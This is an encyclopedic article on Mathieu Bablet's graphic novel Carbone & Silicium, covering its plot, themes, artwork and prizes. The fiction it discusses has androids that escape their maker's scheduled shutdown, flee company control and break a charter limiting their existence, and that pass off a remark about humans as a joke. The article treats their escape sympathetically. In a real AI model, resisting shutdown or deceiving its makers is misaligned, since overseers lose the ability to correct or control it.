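# Mathieu Bablet's graphic novel Carbone &amp; Silicium

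## The book, its author and the story it tells

The French artist Mathieu Bablet wrote and drew *Carbone & Silicium*, a science-fiction comic that Ankama published in August 2020. It belongs to the French-language comics tradition, *bande dessinée*, whose books are usually large hardback albums. At around 270 pages, it is several times as long as an ordinary album. The main characters are two androids, human-looking robots that in this story have minds of their own. A Californian laboratory builds them in 2046 to look after old people and gives them a lifespan of fifteen years. Both outlive that limit, and Bablet follows them for nearly three centuries as human civilisation collapses.

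Carbone and Silicium (Carbon and Silicon in the English edition) are named after the chemical elements that form the basis of living things and computer chips, respectively. A Dutch-speaking reader on Goodreads points out that the two elements bond into silicon carbide, a material that is almost impossible to destroy, and sees the same attraction between the characters.

The album measures 24 by 32 centimetres. Ankama's *Carbone & Silicium* page lists 277 pages, while RERO's library record, *Carbone & Silicium* (2021), lists 267 and an afterword by the French novelist Alain Damasio. Pieuvre, a Canadian culture site, reports that Bablet spent four years on the book. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln says he didn't start until 2018, after a break. Both can be true if the four years are counted from the release of his previous science-fiction book in 2016.

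The American publisher Magnetic Press released an English translation in hardback to comic shops on 15 December 2021, according to PREVIEWSworld's *Carbon & Silicon HC (MR)* listing. The Portobello Bookshop's *Carbon & Silicon* page dates the paperback to August 2024. Scratch Books published the Dutch edition in 2022, according to Moors Magazine's *mathieu bablet carbon & silicium*. In May 2022, Ankama published a second French edition that gives more prominence to the drawings.

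### Bablet and his three books about the apocalypse

Bablet, born in 1987, comes from Grenoble and studied at ENAAI, a school of applied arts in Chambéry. Just after leaving the school, he sent Ankama the proposal for his first book, *La Belle Mort*. The comics author Run quickly accepted it for Label 619, according to Japan Expo's *Mathieu Bablet*. Run founded the label in 2008 as a collection within Ankama. It became an independent studio in 2019 and moved to the publisher Rue de Sèvres in 2021. Bablet now helps manage it.

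*La Belle Mort* (2011) already took place after an apocalypse. According to Geek-Art's *The Journey Begins by Mathieu Bablet*, he followed it with *Adrastée*, a two-volume fable drawn from Greek mythology that he began publishing in 2013, then *Shangri-La* in 2016 and, from 2018, the fantasy series *Midnight Tales*, which he led with a group of other artists. *Shangri-La* made his name, selling 75,000 copies according to Geek-Art and nearly 100,000 in France alone according to Akademibokhandeln. The Angoulême comics festival included it in its official selection for 2017. More recently he has worked as art director and writer of the video game *Cairn*, a job he discusses in Ubisoft's *Mode Coop, Episode 7* (2026).

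*Carbone & Silicium* is the second of three books that Bablet called a "thematic trilogy about the apocalypse" in *With 'Silent Jenny,' Mathieu Bablet explores community, purpose, and mobile cities*, an April 2026 interview with the comics site AIPT. The books share no plot, and he said people can read them in any order. The first, *Shangri-La*, is about consumerism and is set on a space station run by a corporation. The third, *Silent Jenny*, which Rue de Sèvres published in October 2025, is set on an Earth without pollinating insects. Its heroine looks for bee DNA to clone the insects back into existence. She has to accept that the old world is gone, according to the publisher's description reprinted in Vol. 1 Brooklyn's *Presenting the Cover of Mathieu Bablet's Graphic Novel "Silent Jenny"* (2026).

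He also told AIPT that he tries a different kind of science fiction in each book: hard science for the first, cyberpunk for *Carbone & Silicium*, and post-apocalyptic dystopia for *Silent Jenny*. Cyberpunk grew up in the 1980s around computer networks, altered bodies and overly powerful corporations, and it combines advanced technology with wretched living conditions. The Dutch trade magazine Computable (2023) recognised the style in *Carbone & Silicium*, where robots want people to treat them as human, while people act like robots because they stay connected all day. The label fits the opening better than the rest of the book. Johan Haneveld, a Dutch reader writing on Goodreads, prefers "post-cyberpunk", since Bablet shows no interest in the excitement of cyberspace or in rebels beating the big companies, which in his story collapse along with everything else.

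### From the laboratory to the last chapters

The story opens in Silicon Valley, in the laboratory of the Tomorrow Foundation. *Elemental Response* (2022), a blog review, describes the two androids as initially just faces fixed to a machine. Noriko Ito, the scientist who leads their design, connects them to the internet to learn all they can about the world, then asks for their first thought. According to one Goodreads reader, they reply that humans are the planet's real problem, then see that they have shocked her and explain that they were joking. Shareholders then choose a blonde woman's body for Carbone and a black man's for Silicium. The company limits the androids' lifespan to fifteen years, mainly because it wants to sell new models at regular intervals.

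Carbone and Silicium grow up inside the laboratory, knowing the outside only as data. Each also has to pull along a processor the size of a large suitcase, plugged in at the navel, according to Zak Webber's *Carbon and Silicon* (2022). When Noriko takes them to India, they run. Silicium gets away, but Carbone trips and falls, and the company takes her back to California. Webber writes that she breaks down and destroys her own legs in a rage, and that she searches the world of information for Silicium but finds no trace of him.

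As Carbone's expiry date arrives, Noriko alters her source code so that her mind can pass into a new body with each generation. Silicium, who is on the run, works out his own method and keeps repairing the body he already has. Carbone then crosses half the world to be with Noriko and is caught in a family quarrel. Noriko has neglected her children for her android and calls having them a selfish mistake. Her youngest daughter resents it, and according to *Elemental Response*, this troubles Carbone more than it troubles Noriko. Noriko dies early in the story.

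From here on the book is a series of meetings and partings. Carbone settles in one place for years at a time and helps the people around her pay their bills and feed their children. Silicium avoids people and travels, eventually covering 87 per cent of the planet's surface, according to Pieuvre. The two meet repeatedly, and the same review says the story takes them to Hong Kong, Algiers, Kyiv and Alaska. A corporation, Mekatronic, hunts them throughout for outliving their limit, and its agents are still pursuing them nearly two centuries later. Violence breaks out at times, as when a human militia attacks the Faceless, a group of android rebels. Over time Carbone gives up on helping. She finds Silicium in the middle of a riot, and the two slip away, leaving the humans behind.

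For a while they live alone together in the upper storeys of a flooded city. This does not last, because she spends more and more of her time in the network, the shared virtual space to which people and androids connect their minds, while he wants to keep seeing the world.

Most reviewers don't reveal the ending, and what is public about it comes largely from readers on Goodreads. One of them quotes an exchange from page 257, some ten or fifteen pages before the end. One speaker asks whether the other knows that leaving again will mean ceasing to function one day, and the other says yes. The reader does not name the speakers, but Carbone gives Silicium much the same warning earlier, so the one leaving is almost certainly Silicium. The same reader quotes a farewell in English, again without naming the speaker: "You belong to the outside. I set you free." Another reader, Paul Spence, describes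 the ending as half the pursuit of a dream and half a renunciation, a merging with others in which the self does not entirely dissolve. That sounds like Carbone's side of the parting. Moors Magazine adds that the two stay friends to the end. Another reader gives the androids' age as 271, which would put the last chapters in about 2317.

### The decline of human civilisation

In 2046, there are more and more old people and nobody has time to look after them, so people build machines to do it. Bablet's later chapters show society failing in much larger ways, but reviewers date hardly any of these failures, so their order here is approximate.

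In its catalogue entry for *Carbone & Silicium*, Mediatoon Foreign Rights names three places where the planet passes the point of no return. In Ukraine, a giant wall keeps migrants out of Western Europe. In Japan, the rising sea has driven the inhabitants to abandon the country. At the North Pole, oil companies have pumped out the last fossil fuels. Bablet links the wall to recent history through what Spence found to be an explicit reference to Alan Kurdi, the three-year-old Syrian refugee whose body washed up on a Turkish beach in 2015.

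During the same decades, people withdraw from the physical world. Carbone likes to meet Silicium at the Hong Kong airport, and each time fewer travellers pass through it, because people who can project their minds across the network have little reason to travel. One Goodreads reader noticed that children have also disappeared from this society. People who live outside the walls face drought and a shortage of medicine, followed by fires and riots.

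Pieuvre lists the main stages of the story in order: ever bloodier wars, mass migration, ecological disasters, the end of capitalism, the total collapse of civilisation, and its rebirth. In between, by Spence's account, corporations turn into sects, and the robots free themselves and become a new form of life. *Elemental Response* describes a whole chapter, set somewhere in this period, in which Silicium is alone in the drowned city and watches whales swim down the streets. Humanity survives, and at one point Carbone meets a village woman who says that she and her family are fairly content with what they have.

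Each android has a theory about why society collapsed. Silicium thinks individuals and society are incompatible because people are irrational, especially in groups. Carbone blames ego and the inability to think beyond oneself, and sees the same pattern of violence and domination returning forever. If they are right, the rebirth at the end only starts another cycle. But Bablet gives readers little evidence to test either theory. As Spence observes, he sketches the collapse without going into its causes. He shows the wall, the empty airport and the flooded streets, but mostly leaves out the decisions that led to them.

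### How Bablet tells and draws it

That gap comes from how Bablet structured the book. He dates his chapters by the androids' age, counting from when the laboratory switches them on. 2DGalleries' *Carbone & Silicium* (2020) shows a pencilled page from a private collection, page 74, with the heading "Year 16, Saint Petersburg" in French. So the first fifteen years take up about a quarter of the book, and some two hundred pages cover the next two and a half centuries.

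Bablet tells the story in jumps through time. According to *Elemental Response*, the intervals are irregular and the chapters vary in length, from a brief encounter over a few pages to twenty pages or more. Spence describes regular jumps of fifteen years, one for each generation of robots, though that may be the lifespan of Carbone's bodies rather than the time between chapters. Either way, readers arrive in a new place without knowing what has happened since the last chapter, and have to work it out from the surroundings. *Elemental Response* connects this with Carbone's state of mind. She feels less and less part of human history, and the reader, who sees only pieces of that history, is in a similar position.

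Most chapters open with a close-up of Carbone's face, a device that links the chapters. Her face is different each time because she is in a different body, but a vertical scar on her forehead identifies her. Pieuvre explains that Carbone cuts the scar herself in each new incarnation. Silicium needs no such mark because he keeps the same face, on a body that he patches up for as long as he can.

Bablet's figures take some getting used to. He draws people and androids alike with small heads on long, thin necks, in a loose style that owes something to manga, and none of them look idealized. The settings are more precise. Pieuvre compares them to an architect's drawings and singles out the future cities and a factory where hundreds of androids hang.

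Bablet often uses colour where other comics might use captions. According to the Slings & Arrows review of the English edition, *Carbon & Silicon*, he ties a small range of colours to each location and mood, so a change of palette shows that the time or place has shifted before anyone speaks. Pages set inside the network look like a photographic negative of the real world. The tones within a scene can be very similar, such as beige on brown or green on blue, and one Goodreads reader complained of needing a strong lamp to make out the details.

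The landscapes also change as the centuries pass. Early on, the backgrounds are mostly grey concrete. Later the cities thin out, and Silicium walks through mountains, forests and open country that Bablet draws with as much care as the towers. Silicium keeps leaving Carbone to see these landscapes, which Spence thought were among the most sublime he had seen in comics.

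## The fifteen-year limit and the androids' escape from it

Silicium can spend centuries walking through those mountains and forests only because he escapes the limits the Tomorrow Foundation placed on him. In the opening chapters, the company owns both androids and has already set the date when they will stop working.

The company builds the androids to care for the old, a lucrative business in this future, as Webber notes in *Carbon and Silicon*. Pieuvre adds that they are also meant for hospitals and for the dying. A carer needs empathy, so the company programs them for altruism. It also gives them far more ability than the job seems to need. According to Computable, Carbone and Silicium have advanced from "basic" to "strong" AI, a common term for a machine with a mind as general as a human's, and have absorbed all the knowledge available online from the invention of writing onward. Webber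 describes them as having all the intellectual and emotional capacities of humans and none of the rights.

### Bodies chosen by shareholders

Carbone and Silicium are already awake when the shareholders choose their bodies. By then the two androids have faces, have seen the internet and have made their first joke, but they have no say in the choice.

*Elemental Response* describes a scene in which the shareholders insist that Silicium, as a black man, should have a smaller penis. One of them asks for bigger breasts for Carbone, and a designer points out that the team will have to offset the extra weight.

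The company probably made the first request because it wants a product that looks friendly and harmless. The shareholders seem to regard a black man's sexuality as a threat to tone down and a white woman's as a selling point, though neither matters for looking after a bedridden old man. The designer's answer is funny but also bleak, because the only problem anyone raises is balance. The company's ownership extends beyond the androids' work to parts of their bodies that the work will never involve.

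There are real precedents for a robot servant with a race. *Les machines et l'éthique de la miscégénation*, Chude-Sokei's essay on race, sex and machines, includes a picture of Rastus, a "mechanical Negro" that S. M. Kinter developed, playing William Tell in 1931. Slama's *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?* traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, and from there to a Czech word for forced labour and an Old Slavic word that first meant slavery. Bablet may not have had Rastus or this etymology in mind, but Webber concludes from the story alone that workers who can think and feel but have no freedom are slaves, however new the technology.

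### Why fifteen years

The company wants the androids to have a short life so that it can keep selling new models, much as phone makers do. Noriko argues for a longer one, warning that if the androids expire too soon, they will be less motivated and work less well. The team compromises on fifteen years, which according to Webber's review is the shortest life in which an android mind can develop and function without despairing at how close its death is.

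Moors Magazine names the same two considerations, profit and motivation. Only profit is a reason to have a limit at all, since motivation is a reason not to set it any lower. No reviewer mentions a technical reason for an android to stop after fifteen years, and the rest of the plot suggests there isn't one.

Webber compares the androids to the replicants of *Blade Runner*. In Ridley Scott's 1982 film, the makers limit their replicants' lives to four years because they fear that older ones will develop emotions of their own. The Tomorrow Foundation, by contrast, needs its androids to have emotions because it sells them as a feature. This creates a problem for the foundation, because a carer who can feel for a dying patient can also have feelings about her own death.

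According to The Slings and Arrows, Bablet opens with an extended look at ethics that sets commercial concerns against scientific purity. Noriko's argument is not especially pure, though. She talks about the quality of the service, perhaps because shareholders will listen to nothing else, and she accepts that the company may choose a date of death. Still, her argument weakens the company's position, because if an android can despair at dying, it has a stake in staying alive and its despair is more than a product fault.

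Webber gives the English term for the limit as "date limit of existence", which sounds like a literal translation from French and recalls *date limite de consommation*, the use-by date on perishable food. The Dutch edition uses a phrase meaning "date of built-in expiration", abbreviated to DIE.

The fifteen-year limit would also be hard on customers. Someone who bought an android carer at seventy could easily outlive it and would then have to buy another, which is presumably why the limit exists.

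### Two ways out

In the summary Fnac (2021) published when it gave the book a prize, the androids try to escape because they are eager to see the world beyond the laboratory. According to Moors Magazine, they also learn early on that the company will shut them down after fifteen years, and they try to escape because they refuse to accept this.

Running away in India could satisfy only the androids' curiosity, because their bodies will shut down at the same deadline wherever they are. Silicium is free, but he has no laboratory and nobody to help him. Carbone is back in California as company property, close to a person who knows how to change her code.

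She takes her capture badly, and her fear of dying turns into hysteria as the fifteen-year limit approaches. The team had settled on fifteen years as a compromise, because they thought it would be long enough for an android to live without crippling despair, but they were wrong about one of the first two androids.

Noriko saves Carbone by rewriting her code, while Silicium survives by repairing himself. Both methods can work because, according to *Elemental Response*, the company designs the androids' *bodies* to shut down.

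Neither method is secure. Silicium will eventually have a breakdown that he can't repair. Carbone depends on a new body for each generation. If that means a generation of androids, the sales cycle that was meant to kill her also supplies her bodies, because she can move into each new model the company releases to replace her. It is harder to say whether the Carbone who wakes up in a new body is still the same person.

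Webber also likens the pair to Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*. Andrew spends much of his long life seeking recognition as human, which people grant only once he has arranged to die. Carbone and Silicium go on living without waiting for anyone's agreement.

The publisher's text for the English edition, reprinted on Whakoom's *Carbon & Silicon* page, calls the book a fable about the ravages of capitalism and the "illusion of transhumanism". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, including ageing and death. The criticism of capitalism is clear in these chapters, where a company sets a lifespan for androids that have no natural one. It is harder to see why transhumanism is an illusion, because the technology works and both androids live for centuries longer. If Bablet thinks transhumanists are wrong, his case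 must rest on what the two do with that time.

### Noriko and her daughter

Noriko helps to set the limit, then breaks it only for the android she loves. This is an act of devotion, but also a private favour that depends on her access to the code.

Noriko has given Carbone the chance to live for centuries. She gives her own children much less, and her youngest daughter, who has had to compete for her attention within an ordinary human lifetime, has good reason to be resentful.

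Carbone is hardly to blame for this, yet she is the one who sympathizes with the daughter. Perhaps she is working as designed, since the company programmed her for altruism. But she is also the favored one in this family, and nobody has assigned her to look after the daughter, so the sympathy may be her own. It also makes Noriko look worse, because Noriko's team builds empathy into a machine and she shows little of it at home.

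Carbone's long journey to Noriko, once her own life is safe, is somewhat similar. The company designed her to care for other people's parents, counting on families being too busy to go to them, yet she chooses to go to the nearest thing she has to a parent.

### What makes them persons

The Slings and Arrows calls the androids' sense of humour the first surprise after they come online. Their opening joke, that humans are the planet's problem, tests how well they understand Noriko. To make it, they need some idea of what she expects to hear, and to take it back, they have to notice that she is shocked. Knowing everything on the internet would not be enough to do either.

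Moors Magazine observes that Carbone looks at people soberly and analytically, as an outsider, but that both androids have emotions, which turn out to be built in. That is no reason to dismiss Carbone's terror as a mere feature, since people do not choose their fear either. The terror is also no use to the company, which wanted carers who understood suffering but could only get them by making androids that suffered too.

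Carbone shows her attachment to Silicium and Noriko by searching the world's data for him and going to find her, both without being asked. No reviewer doubts the bond between Carbone and Silicium, though they may disagree about what it is. Webber calls Silicium Carbone's brother, while Pieuvre calls the story an improbable love affair.

Carbone and Silicium start out identical but, as Pieuvre points out, end up with opposite personalities. Both were programmed for altruism, yet Silicium goes out of his way to avoid people. This is the most telling evidence that his programming did not settle what he would want once he could choose. It also weakens a possible defense of the company, that an android programmed for altruism loses nothing by serving because serving is what it wants.

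Carbone's case is less clear-cut, because for a long time she goes on doing roughly what the company made her for. She lives among people and helps them, but she now chooses whom to help and can leave. Eventually she does leave, which is probably the best proof that she had been helping by choice.

### The hunt and the other androids

Pieuvre reports that Mekatronic pursues both androids for breaking a robot charter that limits how long they may exist. By then the limit is more than a design decision, because the charter makes it an offence for the androids to outlive it.

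The hunt is still going nearly two centuries later, which *Elemental Response* finds improbable. The hunters work for Mekatronic, the company that bought the androids' original maker. Whoever first ordered the hunt must be dead by then, and the two prototypes must be hopelessly out of date, so it is unclear what Mekatronic would do with them if it caught them.

In the early decades, the company would have good reason to spend money on making the two androids disappear. By outliving their expiry date, they prove that the date is unnecessary. Other androids might copy them, and customers might ask why they have to keep buying the replacements that the company depends on for income.

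But the answer holds only as long as there is a market, and capitalism ends in Bablet's future. The corporations later turn into sects, which might help explain the hunt, since a sect can keep enforcing a rule after everyone has forgotten its purpose. But no reviewer reports that Bablet makes this connection. Without it, the later part of the hunt makes more sense as a plot device that adds danger to a book of mostly conversation and travel than as something a business would do.

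Noriko's change to the code does not help the other androids, who are presumably still bound by the charter. Judging by the reviews, their struggle takes place mostly in the background. Reviewers mention the rebels called the Faceless and the robots' eventual freedom, but none explains how the robots win it or whether Carbone and Silicium play any part.

Computable asks whether empathetic androids, designed not to repeat human mistakes, could do better than people have, or whether that design makes them the image of their makers. The Faceless would be a natural test, since they are androids acting as a group, and Silicium thinks humans go wrong in groups. Webber mentions only one clash, in which the humans attack.

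## Carbone in the network, Silicium in the world

Once Carbone and Silicium have escaped the fifteen-year limit, they have to find something to do with the extra centuries. Webber, in *Carbon and Silicon*, calls this a problem that no human ever has to face. The two androids started with the same mind but respond to it in opposite ways.

### One design, two persons

Their lives first diverge sharply in India, by accident, when Carbone trips. If Silicium had fallen instead, he would have spent the following years in California with Noriko, and Carbone would have had to teach herself to survive.

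Those years may explain why Carbone goes on to live among people while Silicium keeps away from them, since she owes her survival to someone who loves her and he owes his to nobody. Their methods of survival also encourage different attitudes to the body. Pieuvre describes Silicium as pragmatic and attached to his, while Carbone, who is always changing form, becomes an idealist. She has little reason to get attached to a body she will leave within fifteen years, whereas he has only one and has to know every joint of it.

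Carbone and Silicium are two persons mostly because of what has happened to each of them. Their looks can't account for much. The shareholders had already made them look different, and strangers may well have treated a blonde woman and a black man differently, but Carbone later changes her face many times and is still recognisably Carbone.

Memory also seems to be what keeps Carbone the same person from one body to the next. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that memory makes someone the same person over time, so a prince who woke up in a cobbler's body and remembered his life as a prince would still be the prince. Carbone passes this test, since she remembers Silicium and keeps arranging to meet him.

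However, Noriko's code may only copy Carbone's mind. If so, the first Carbone dies on schedule after fifteen years, and another android wakes up with her memories and notices no gap. Silicium also began with the same mind as Carbone, but nobody would say that he is Carbone, so an exact match at one moment doesn't make two androids one person. The successive Carbones seem easier to count as one person mainly because each takes over as the last one stops, so there are never two who could both claim to be Carbone.

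The scar Carbone cuts into each new forehead can't settle whether she is still the same person, because a copy would remember the scar and cut it too. It does show that she wants to remain the same person and wants others to see it.

Silicium seems to have no such problem, but he has been replacing parts of himself for more than two centuries. Paul Spence writes in a Goodreads review that Silicium patches himself up to the extreme limit, and that both androids shed sex, ethnicity and eventually the human shape. Silicium's face stays the same, but there may be little else left of the body that ran away in India. He is like the ship of Theseus, which is replaced plank by plank. It isn't obvious that changing a piece at a time preserves more of a person than changing all at once, as Carbone does.

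### Inside the network

Carbone had already experienced something like the network in the laboratory. Webber writes that the androids could enter the streams of data around the globe as if through a doorway, and that a nanosecond in those streams could last an eternity.

Later she spends more and more time in the shared network, where time stretches in the same way. In *Elemental Response*, the blogger Calvin Pitt writes that Carbone can process a million thoughts in the time it takes to say one word aloud. At one thought a second, a million thoughts take eleven and a half days. If saying a word takes half a second, a single day outside amounts to about 5,500 years of thinking inside. Bablet need not have worked any of this out, but it suggests that, unless she slows herself down, Carbone waits more than a week for each word Silicium says.

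Bablet draws the network as a place, because a comic can't show a million thoughts. Webber compares it to a Hindu temple designed by M. C. Escher, the Dutch artist known for impossible buildings, and notes that Carbone enters it straight from the squalor of the human world. Pitt likens it to architecture on overexposed film, and The Slings and Arrows mentions the ghostly figures that sometimes appear in it. The colours are reversed, as in a photographic negative, which keeps every outline of the original and changes only the light. This suits the network, which looks strange but takes its shapes from the world Carbone wants to leave.

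Bablet also uses colour to show what the androids see, on pages that Pieuvre describes as tinted cream, burgundy and black. So although Silicium loves the physical world, he doesn't see it quite as a human does.

### The case for each life

Goodreads reader Fátima Embark quotes a speech in Spanish that makes the case for the network. She doesn't name the speaker, but the views are Carbone's. The speaker argues that a body can reach the end of its search for satisfaction, and that if it is only a set of chemical impulses, there is no point in doing anything more with it. In the network there is no time, space or desire, and minds are like drops of rain that fall separately for a moment before they join a river.

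Carbone wants more than comfort from the network. She blames human violence on ego, and minds without desires that flow into one another would have little ego left. Spence quotes the principle behind this, that "wisdom and intelligence can only be collective." He also describes her setting up an emancipation movement for robots, which aims to give up physical bodies and move into the network. So Carbone does help to free other androids, though she wants to free them from their bodies as well as their owners. She is still something of a carer, because although she has stopped helping people with their bills, she is trying to improve life for a group.

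The river is also the weak point of the speech. Carbone and Silicium became two distinct persons by living through different things. Minds that share every experience would become more and more alike, and the network could quickly undo the differences the two androids developed over centuries. Carbone accepts this and may even want it, but Silicium would lose the separate life he has built.

Silicium doesn't seem to argue his side at such length. Spence writes that Silicium claims an individual right to escape and wants to see everything there is to see. Another reader on the site, yelenska, adds that he wants to enjoy the planet without bothering about things he considers inessential, including social causes. These aims are selfish for a machine built to look after the sick, but they harm nobody.

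He could make a better argument. As Moors Magazine points out, the androids discover early on that the real world is different from the gigabytes that made them what they are. They had all the world's recorded knowledge when they ran away in India, and they ran because it wasn't enough. By moving into the network, Carbone goes back to knowing the world as data, as she did when the company owned her.

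Spence goes further and calls the body the androids' only means of perceiving the world, and therefore of developing emotions. This is plausible for perception, if he means the physical world, but doubtful for emotions. The androids were only faces attached to a machine when they made their first joke and saw that it had upset Noriko. They seem to have had some feeling for other people before they had arms or legs, so a mind in the network might keep its emotions too. But it would have nothing like a forest to feel them about unless somebody created one in the network.

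### Worn-out bodies and failing networks

Carbone objects to Silicium's life because he will one day be beyond repair. Pitt agrees, but thinks both androids have blind spots, because the wireless networks Carbone depends on will also fail one day.

Silicium has the easier reply. He knows that he will stop working, and he has accepted it by the time he leaves for good. When he broke the law to avoid being switched off, he was escaping a date that a company had chosen to suit its sales. Nobody has scheduled the death he now faces, and he prefers the life he has chosen to a longer one spent indoors.

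Pitt supplies Carbone's reply when he suggests that the network's failure may seem as remote to her as the heat death of the universe does to him. On the rough figures above, a network that lasts another ten years outside gives her some twenty million years inside. But the reply works only while the machines keep running, and drought, riots and shortages are wearing down the societies that might maintain them. If every android follows Carbone into the network, nobody with hands will be left to replace the broken parts, and she can't repair a distant machine by thinking faster. She needs at least a few people, or androids, who choose to live more as Silicium does.

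Pitt's other complaint is more damaging. He never sees the connected minds use their time and joint intelligence to come up with a useful idea or materially improve their circumstances. He guesses that they don't need to, since they can stay in their bubble forever. That would be a fair answer if Carbone wanted only peace, but she also claims that intelligence is collective, and millions of years of collective thought should produce at least a plan for keeping the power on.

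Another Goodreads reader, Nicolas, has a similar complaint about the androids as individuals. At one point Silicium accuses Carbone of petty-bourgeois thinking. Nicolas agrees with him, but says she goes on thinking that way for another hundred years and both androids remain stuck in the stereotypes of our time.

Part of the explanation must be that Bablet, as a human, can draw a mind that thinks two million times faster than his but can't write down what it would think of. The absence of the network's ideas from the book therefore doesn't prove that joined minds would be useless. Still, he could have shown results, such as a cure or a repaired city, without the reasoning behind them, and he seems to have left them out.

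### The people who stay connected

Human beings make much the same choice as Carbone, but earlier. The Slings and Arrows describes the book as the downfall of an "addicted humanity". According to Pieuvre, people prefer their virtual connections to real life but remain prisoners of the physical world. They have less excuse than Carbone, who needs only a working machine, because they still need water, food and medicine, which run short while their attention is elsewhere.

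Pieuvre adds that only the robots can still be moved by the beauty of nature. Spence connects this with what the French philosopher Baptiste Morizot calls a "crisis of sensitivity", people's shrinking ability to notice, feel and understand other living things. The androids deplore this loss in one human generation after another.

By the later chapters, though, the contrast is no longer simply between people and machines. Carbone has followed the humans into the network, and it is mostly Silicium who still looks at whales and mountains, which is the reverse of what their names suggest.

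This bears on the publisher's phrase "illusion of transhumanism", which the bookseller Scifier reprints. The androids do gain extra centuries of life, and Silicium does not oppose transhumanism in practice. He has reached 270 by repeatedly rebuilding his own body, and a human who did the same would be a model transhumanist.

The publisher's phrase fits better if the illusion is that a mind can leave the physical world behind, though it still describes what happens to the humans much better than it describes Carbone. People in the story try to leave and neglect the planet that feeds them. Carbone has more success, but she still relies on hardware that somebody has to maintain. Bablet doesn't present her as a fool. She gains speed, company and some relief from a world that has worn her out, and neither she nor Silicium has won the argument when they part.

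### Whether people can live together

Silicium's theory that people are too irrational for society would justify avoiding them altogether. According to Pieuvre, he uses it to explain why civilisations have been collapsing and starting again for thousands of years.

Silicium's argument is weak. Irrational people have always lived in societies, and many laws and customs exist because people can't rely on one another to be reasonable. If civilisation keeps starting again, people can evidently build societies but fail to keep them going. Silicium is also a poor witness, since he has spent most of his life avoiding what he describes.

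A Goodreads reader, M. J., calls roughly the last 120 pages Hobbesian and tires of what they see as political defeatism. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, also expected people to fight one another if left to themselves. But he thought they could agree to obey a ruler who would keep the peace, while Silicium proposes no remedy and goes walking.

Carbone is a better witness because she tried for a long time before she gave up. According to Pitt, she thinks humans suffer from constantly comparing themselves with others. This explanation is more precise than Silicium's, and it suggests a remedy, since people who stopped comparing themselves might stop fighting. She looks for that remedy in the network, where merged minds have nobody to compare themselves with. She has lost faith in people but still believes in living as a group.

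Both androids therefore doubt that separate individuals can form a lasting society. Silicium responds by keeping his individuality and doing without society, while Carbone is ready to give up much of hers to keep the group.

The contented village woman whom Carbone meets is evidence against them both, because she is a separate person who lives among others without fighting anyone. Pitt wonders whether hers is the life without comparison that Carbone has in mind, and whether being content with less might be the answer. He doubts, though, that Bablet has a solution or that either android is much interested in finding one. One woman's word is weak evidence about a whole village, let alone a civilisation. She may be content because the village is small, or because she has no rich neighbours to envy. Even so, she manages without a network or solitude, and Carbone doesn't seem to draw any lesson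 from her.

Bablet has since spoken more hopefully about small groups. He told AIPT in April 2026 that he used to believe voting and demonstrations could improve daily life, but now thinks people must create "on the margins, new ways of inhabiting the world", in communities that are more equal and less hierarchical. *Le Monde* headlined an October 2025 interview with his remark that forming a society is, in the end, the only possible way.

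Bablet's 2026 remarks are about *Silent Jenny*, whose characters live in mobile cities called monads. He made them at least six years after writing *Carbone & Silicium*, so they aren't evidence of what he believed then, but they show how far his views now are from Silicium's theory. Asked to imagine his own monad, he described one with no leader, a huge greenhouse and a major role for art. Its members would take special care of children and old people, whereas in *Carbone & Silicium* the children disappear and the old people get androids.

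## How critics and juries received the book

Within fifteen months of its publication in August 2020, *Carbone & Silicium* won two French prizes and was one of five finalists for a third. Only a minority of readers found the androids' thinking stale or the book's politics defeatist.

### Two prizes and a near miss

The bookshop chain Fnac and the public radio station France Inter award the Prix BD Fnac France Inter. For the 2021 prize, Fnac's booksellers named their 21 favourite comics of the previous year. Thirty members of the public then read and rated all 21 to select five finalists. More than 2,500 people had applied to take part, according to Fnac (2020). A committee of journalists and Fnac booksellers picked the winner, and the broadcaster Antoine de Caunes announced it live on his France Inter show on 6 January 2021.

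Bablet's was the only science fiction book among the five. It beat *Anaïs Nin: Sur la mer des mensonges*, Léonie Bischoff's book about the writer; *La Bombe*, a history of the atomic bomb by Alcante, Laurent-Frédéric Bollée and Denis Rodier; *L'Accident de chasse*, by David L. Carlson and Landis Blair; and *Peau d'homme*, by Hubert and Zanzim.

To win, a book had to please shop staff and then general readers before journalists had a say. Fnac, France's largest bookseller, sells more than eight million comics a year and has an obvious interest in a winner it can sell. It promised the winner special attention in its shops and a campaign on France Inter. That doesn't make the choice a bad one. Thirty ordinary readers put the book in their top five, which suggests that a long, melancholy story about the end of civilisation is easier to enjoy than it sounds.

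The critics preferred Hubert and Zanzim's *Peau d'homme* to Bablet's book. In November 2020, France's association of comics critics and journalists, ACBD (2020), chose fifteen books in the first ballot for its 2021 Grand Prix, including *Carbone & Silicium*. Bablet's book remained on the list when ACBD cut it to five on 21 November, but after a third ballot, ACBD announced on 1 December that *Peau d'homme* had won. Five weeks later, the Fnac committee considered both books and chose Bablet's.

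The two shortlists had three titles in common, so critics and the public mostly agreed on what was worth reading that year. Despite their different settings, both winners have a heroine who learns about people by changing bodies, though only the heroine of *Peau d'homme* can change back. She lives in the Renaissance and slips into a man's skin to find out how men live and to get to know the one she has to marry.

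France was in lockdown that November, so the critics debated by video call. In the book, people similarly stop travelling because they can meet in the network.

The book's second prize was the 2021 Prix Utopiales BD, which is worth 2,000 euros and awarded by a science-fiction comics club at the Nantes municipal library. The science-fiction news site File 770 reports that the organisers announced the winner on 31 October at Utopiales, the city's international science-fiction festival. They also presented the 2020 prize there, to Merwan for *Mécanique céleste*.

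Critics have kept an eye on Bablet since then. ACBD (2025) put *Silent Jenny* among the five finalists for its 2026 Grand Prix.

The association's 2020 shortlist is also some of the best evidence of what the French press thought of *Carbone & Silicium*, because detailed reviews from the big national papers are hard to find. The board that signed the announcement included journalists from *Télérama*, France Culture, the trade weekly *Livres Hebdo* and the comics site BoDoï. But a ballot doesn't show why people voted as they did, and the reviewers who explain their opinions mostly write for smaller outlets in Canada, the Netherlands and the English-speaking world. Nearly all of them love the book, perhaps partly because reviewers for small sites tend to pick books they expect to like.

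### Beautiful places, odd people

Critics give the drawing their warmest praise. Pieuvre calls the book a masterpiece, a word its reviewer claims never to use lightly, and credits the script and the pictures equally. Moors Magazine also calls it a masterpiece and recommends at least three readings, because anyone who races through the first time, as the reviewer did, will miss details in both the art and the text. The Slings and Arrows admires Bablet's stamina in filling more than 250 pages without skimping on individual panels.

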